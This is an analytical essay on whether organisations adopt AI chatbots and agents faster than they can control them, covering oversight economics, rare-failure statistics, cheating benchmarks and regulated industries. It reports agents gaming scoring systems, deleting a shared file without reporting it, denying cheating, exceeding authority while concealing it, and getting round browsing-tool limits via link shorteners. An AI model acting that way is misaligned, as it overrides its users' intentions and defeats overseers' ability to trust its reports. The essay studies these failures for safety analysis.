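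Chatbots provide some support for the claim that organisations give too little weight to harm they don't bear. New York kept MyCity running for 22 months after reporters showed that it gave illegal advice, and Aesthetify did not test its chatbot properly before launch. But Alaska's courts and Britain's digital service both held back chatbots that were not accurate enough. The record also includes long-lasting harm to outsiders, but hardly any rare disasters, because the typical chatbot error is common and small.

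The chatbot cases can't show that organisations adopt systems faster than they learn to control them, because nobody had trouble controlling these chatbots. Aesthetify and New York could both switch theirs off once they decided to. The cases are evidence of how organisations behave when software is unreliable, but extending the argument to systems that resist correction requires other evidence.

### Competition and the decision to stop checking

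*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes a scenario in which competition pushes companies to delegate work to AIs because they are "cheaper, more efficient, and more reliable than human labor". People check the output carefully at first. After months or years without a correction, companies drop the checks to save money, and later they give the AIs vague goals, bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies and countries that resist lose out to those that don't.

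Organisations have delegated work to LLM chatbots without knowing how often they were wrong. This doesn't fit Hendrycks's assumption about reliability, so delegation may start earlier than he expects. But noticing errors also gives people a reason to keep checking, and on this point his account of how oversight disappears is quite plausible.

Suppose the insurer can pay a person $25 to check each claim, and that person catches every serious failure. With the check, the insurer keeps $15 of its $40 saving. Without it, the insurer pays an average of $20 a claim for its share of the harm and keeps the other $20, so it stops checking. If the agent failed twice as often, that share would average $40 a claim and the insurer would keep the check. The more reliable agent therefore does more harm in this example, because it fails rarely enough that the insurer saves money by not checking its work.

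Competition makes this worse, because an insurer that keeps the check earns $5 less per claim than a rival that drops it, and the rival can use that money to cut its prices. A rule requiring every insurer to check would remove the rival's advantage.

Hendrycks then argues that the AIs that spread will tend to be selfish, because AI agents vary, companies copy the designs that succeed, and an agent with looser limits has more ways to succeed. For example, an agent whose rule is "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything a law-abiding agent can, and more.

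Companies also have a reason to choose obedient agents, because customers will complain about an agent that deletes a colleague's files to finish its own task. This pressure works only against behaviour that customers can see, so it might equally favour agents that hide what they did. Customer-service chatbots don't help to settle which kind of agent it favours, because they have few opportunities to break rules for their own benefit.

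*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government through ordinary trends and incentives, even if AIs aren't selfish and their abilities don't suddenly leap. It warns that this could end in an existential catastrophe. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does more of this work, companies and governments will need people less and have less reason to listen to them. Each decision to adopt AI can be sensible for whoever makes it, just as it was sensible for each insurer in the model of informational cascades to copy its predecessors.

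*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a similar one by Kasirzadeh (2025) for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. The objection is fair, because people who are losing their jobs and influence still have some of both for a while and can use them to slow the process. At Commonwealth Bank, a union got 45 job cuts reversed in about a month, but the staff there knew they were losing their jobs. If a government slowly stops needing its citizens' taxes, there may be no single event for anyone to oppose.

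Replacing a rule-based system also has little to do with this kind of disempowerment, because the case for gradual disempowerment depends on AI replacing people. When an LLM replaces a script, nobody loses the influence that comes from voting or earning wages. Evidence about Klarna's staff is therefore more relevant than evidence about Google's voice assistant.

### Failures that a trial doesn't show

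Organisations usually learn about errors by running a trial, which works well for common errors. A chatbot that misleads one customer in 50 will do so about 20 times in 1,000 conversations. The insurer's agent fails seriously once in 10,000 runs, so the chance that a trial of 1,000 runs contains no such failure is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{1000}\approx 0.90.$$

| Runs in the trial | Chance of no failure at 1 in 100 | Chance of no failure at 1 in 10,000 |
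|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | Under 0.01% | 90% |
| 10,000 | Practically zero | 37% |
| 30,000 | Practically zero | 5% |

An insurer that handles a million claims a year would then have about 100 serious failures in its first year, even though its trial had looked perfect.

A careful insurer would not conclude from a clean trial that the agent is safe. Suppose the insurer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent fails, on average, once in 10,000 runs and a 50% chance that it never fails. After 1,000 clean runs, there is still a 47.5% chance that the agent is the kind that fails, so the insurer has learned almost nothing. A board that sees "no serious incidents" in a report may wrongly treat it as good news.

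These figures also hold only if somebody notices every failure. If the insurer notices only one in five, perhaps because exposed records don't turn up for sale until a year later, the chance that a trial appears free of failures rises to 98%.

Companies could detect rare failures by sharing their trial results. If an agent exposes records in about one of every 10,000 claims, and 100 insurers each test it on 1,000 claims, about 90 of them will see no failure and may buy the agent with confidence. Together, the insurers will see about ten failures, and the chance that all 100 trials are clean is about 1 in 22,000. The industry can therefore learn about failures that a single company would probably miss, but only if the insurers that see them report them. They may not want to, because reporting exposed records is embarrassing.

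The developers of AI models can see far more than insurers can. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find the four incidents in the cybersecurity tests, and no insurer has anything like that many. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, covers a milder problem. Automated monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its completions, which are single outputs. But an agent can produce dozens of completions during one task. If the rate were exactly 0.01% and each task took 50 completions, about one task in 200 would include a violation.

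Airlines and chemical plants handle rare failures by studying near misses, which are much more common than accidents. AI companies could similarly study cases where an agent tries to get around a restriction and fails. This works only if those attempts are a good guide to disasters, and there have been too few disasters to check whether they are.

### How often agents cheat

Testers can also make bad behaviour more frequent by giving agents tasks in which cheating is easy. Gray Swan, a security start-up, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. The tracker reports how often 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal explains that cheating means fooling the scoring system, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, or crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a large file that another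 team was still using and did not report it.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The four models with downloadable weights cheated in between 16.6% and 44.1% of runs. Small differences in the table mean little, since the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5's rate is 1.2% to 7.8%. The rates also don't predict how often an agent will cheat in an ordinary office, where many tasks offer no shortcut. But the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance, so a buyer's choice of model can greatly affect how often its agent cheats.

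Telling agents not to cheat reduces cheating but does not eliminate it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks with three sets of instructions. With no warning, 37% of the apparent successes involved cheating. An explicit list of forbidden behaviour and a threat of automatic failure cut the models' tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still had successes that relied on cheating, and four cheated more under some of the stricter instructions. Asking agents afterwards whether they cheated is also unreliable. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and that all five cheated and most would not admit it.

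Some evidence supports the view that these problems will fade. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5. In a different test, which gave programming agents the opportunity to do something destructive, *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports a rate of 40–48% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 18–25% for Mythos Preview. Chatbots have made fewer factual errors as models improved, so it is natural to expect similar progress from agents.

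However, a more capable model doesn't always behave better. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra took unauthorised hostile actions more often than two older OpenAI models. The actions were all simulated, and the testers had turned off the safeguards that normally block such activity, so customers would not have seen the same behaviour. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test. The two tests measure different things, and a model can do well on one kind of test and badly on another. Google's newest models, for instance, cheated more than OpenAI's but were among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

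Ability and obedience should be treated separately. A model that knows more tax law makes fewer mistakes about tax without any further work, but a model that is better at finding solutions will also be better at finding forbidden ones. Faisal adds that in research Anthropic published in August, models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. So the objection that errors fade as models improve is strong for unreliability but much weaker for uncontrollability, where progress depends on developers working on the problem and testing for it.

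Most of the harm reported outside tests has been small so far. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about agents from public posts. An LLM sorted them, and nobody verified the events. About 79% involved negligible or minor harm, and 121 (3.4%) involved irreversible or critical harm. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a much stricter catalogue by the research group METR, lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its authority and took steps to conceal something. Neither collection gives a failure rate, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble.

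*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of its own use of Claude. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic informed the agencies, briefed the White House and said the real-world impact was minimal.

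*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This is good evidence that a company can notice poor control and restrict a capable system before anyone suffers serious harm. Anthropic also gave up fairly little, because an evaluation can often use a copy of a website. A company whose customers pay for agents that work on the live web would lose much more by cutting off that access.

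### Whether buyers can pick the safer agent

If buyers preferred agents that rarely cheat, developers would have a commercial reason to make them. There is no public data on whether buyers prefer such agents. Gray Swan's tracker is too new to have influenced many purchases, and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) notes that most public safety data comes from the developers themselves.

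Kaltenpoth and Müller (2025), in *Getting in Contract with Large Language Models*, explain why buyers might find it hard to judge an LLM by comparing an organisation that adopts one to an employer who can't see how good a worker is before hiring, or what the worker does afterwards. The used-car market is the standard example of hidden quality. Buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, so they won't pay more for a good car, and sellers of good cars leave the market.

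The same could happen to well-controlled agents. Suppose a second agent fails only once in 100,000 claims and costs the insurer $1 more per claim. It reduces the insurer's share of the harm from $20 to $2 per claim, so it is easily worth the extra dollar. But if the insurer tries each agent on 1,000 claims, there is a 90% chance that neither has a serious failure. The insurer then sees no difference in reliability and buys the cheaper agent, which rewards its developer for spending less on control.

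Kaltenpoth and Müller suggest that buyers test models themselves or rely on benchmarks, and keep monitoring the models after purchase. A benchmark like Gray Swan's could help a lot, because one organisation pays for a difficult test and every buyer can use the result. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them. It also sells private evaluations to those developers, which is a conflict of interest, although it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on such conflicts.

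Researchers could test whether buyers use these results by comparing sales before and after publication. If customers moved from models that cheat in half of all runs to similarly priced models that cheat in 1%, their choices would be helping to control AI. If sales followed only price and ability, developers would need another reason to reduce cheating. Companies might also use a model that cheats often because their task gives it no chance to cheat, so researchers would have to look at what buyers use the models for.

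### Aviation, medicine and banking

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to transform society over decades. They argue that inventing AI methods, developing applications and adopting them each happen at their own speed. A laboratory can improve a model in months, while a hospital may need years to change how its staff work. They expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, which challenges the claim that organisations will adopt AI faster than they can control it. Their examples, as reported in Prospect magazine, include AI tools for predicting conditions such as sepsis, which have often failed in real hospitals, and self-driving cars, which have taken much longer than expected because unusual situations keep arising.

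Aviation fits this view best. Regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can establish that with a trial, because 95% confidence would require about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340 years of nonstop flying by 1,000 aircraft. Manufacturers therefore have to show from the design itself that the software will work as intended, which is feasible for fixed rules and extremely hard for an LLM. An airline's website has no such requirement, so Air Canada could use a chatbot there that gave passengers bad advice, even though it would never have been approved for a cockpit.

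In medicine too, adoption was faster where LLMs did not need a regulator's permission, even within the same hospitals. In October 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration's list of authorised AI medical devices had 692 entries, none of which used an LLM. Doctors at several American hospitals were already using LLMs to draft replies to patients, which did not require the agency's permission.

The sepsis tools support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument less well than they first appear to. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan found that a tool from the health-records company Epic, which was not an LLM, missed about two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. Although the tool was safety-critical, hundreds of hospitals had already adopted it because they could switch it on inside software they already had.

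The evidence from banking is mixed. American regulators told banks in 2011 to have their models checked by people who had not built them. Bank of America's assistant Erica had handled more than two billion customer interactions by April 2024 without generative AI. But Klarna, which holds a Swedish banking licence, launched its LLM assistant in February 2024. Rules about models are strictest for decisions such as lending, and may do little to slow the adoption of customer-service chatbots.

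Self-driving cars show how quickly visible harm can lead to correction. In October 2023 a car operated by Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The case involved an injured person, a clearly responsible company and a regulator that could take the cars off the road, all of which may be missing when an AI agent alters an insurer's records without anyone noticing.

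*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that adoption is slow in dangerous fields and that AI's abilities are ahead of its reliability, but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate AI's impact. Both sides could be right about different organisations. AI systems can do serious damage without flying planes or diagnosing patients, as when agents taking a test attacked Hugging Face. Most of the work that companies now give to agents, such as programming and handling records, needs no licence.
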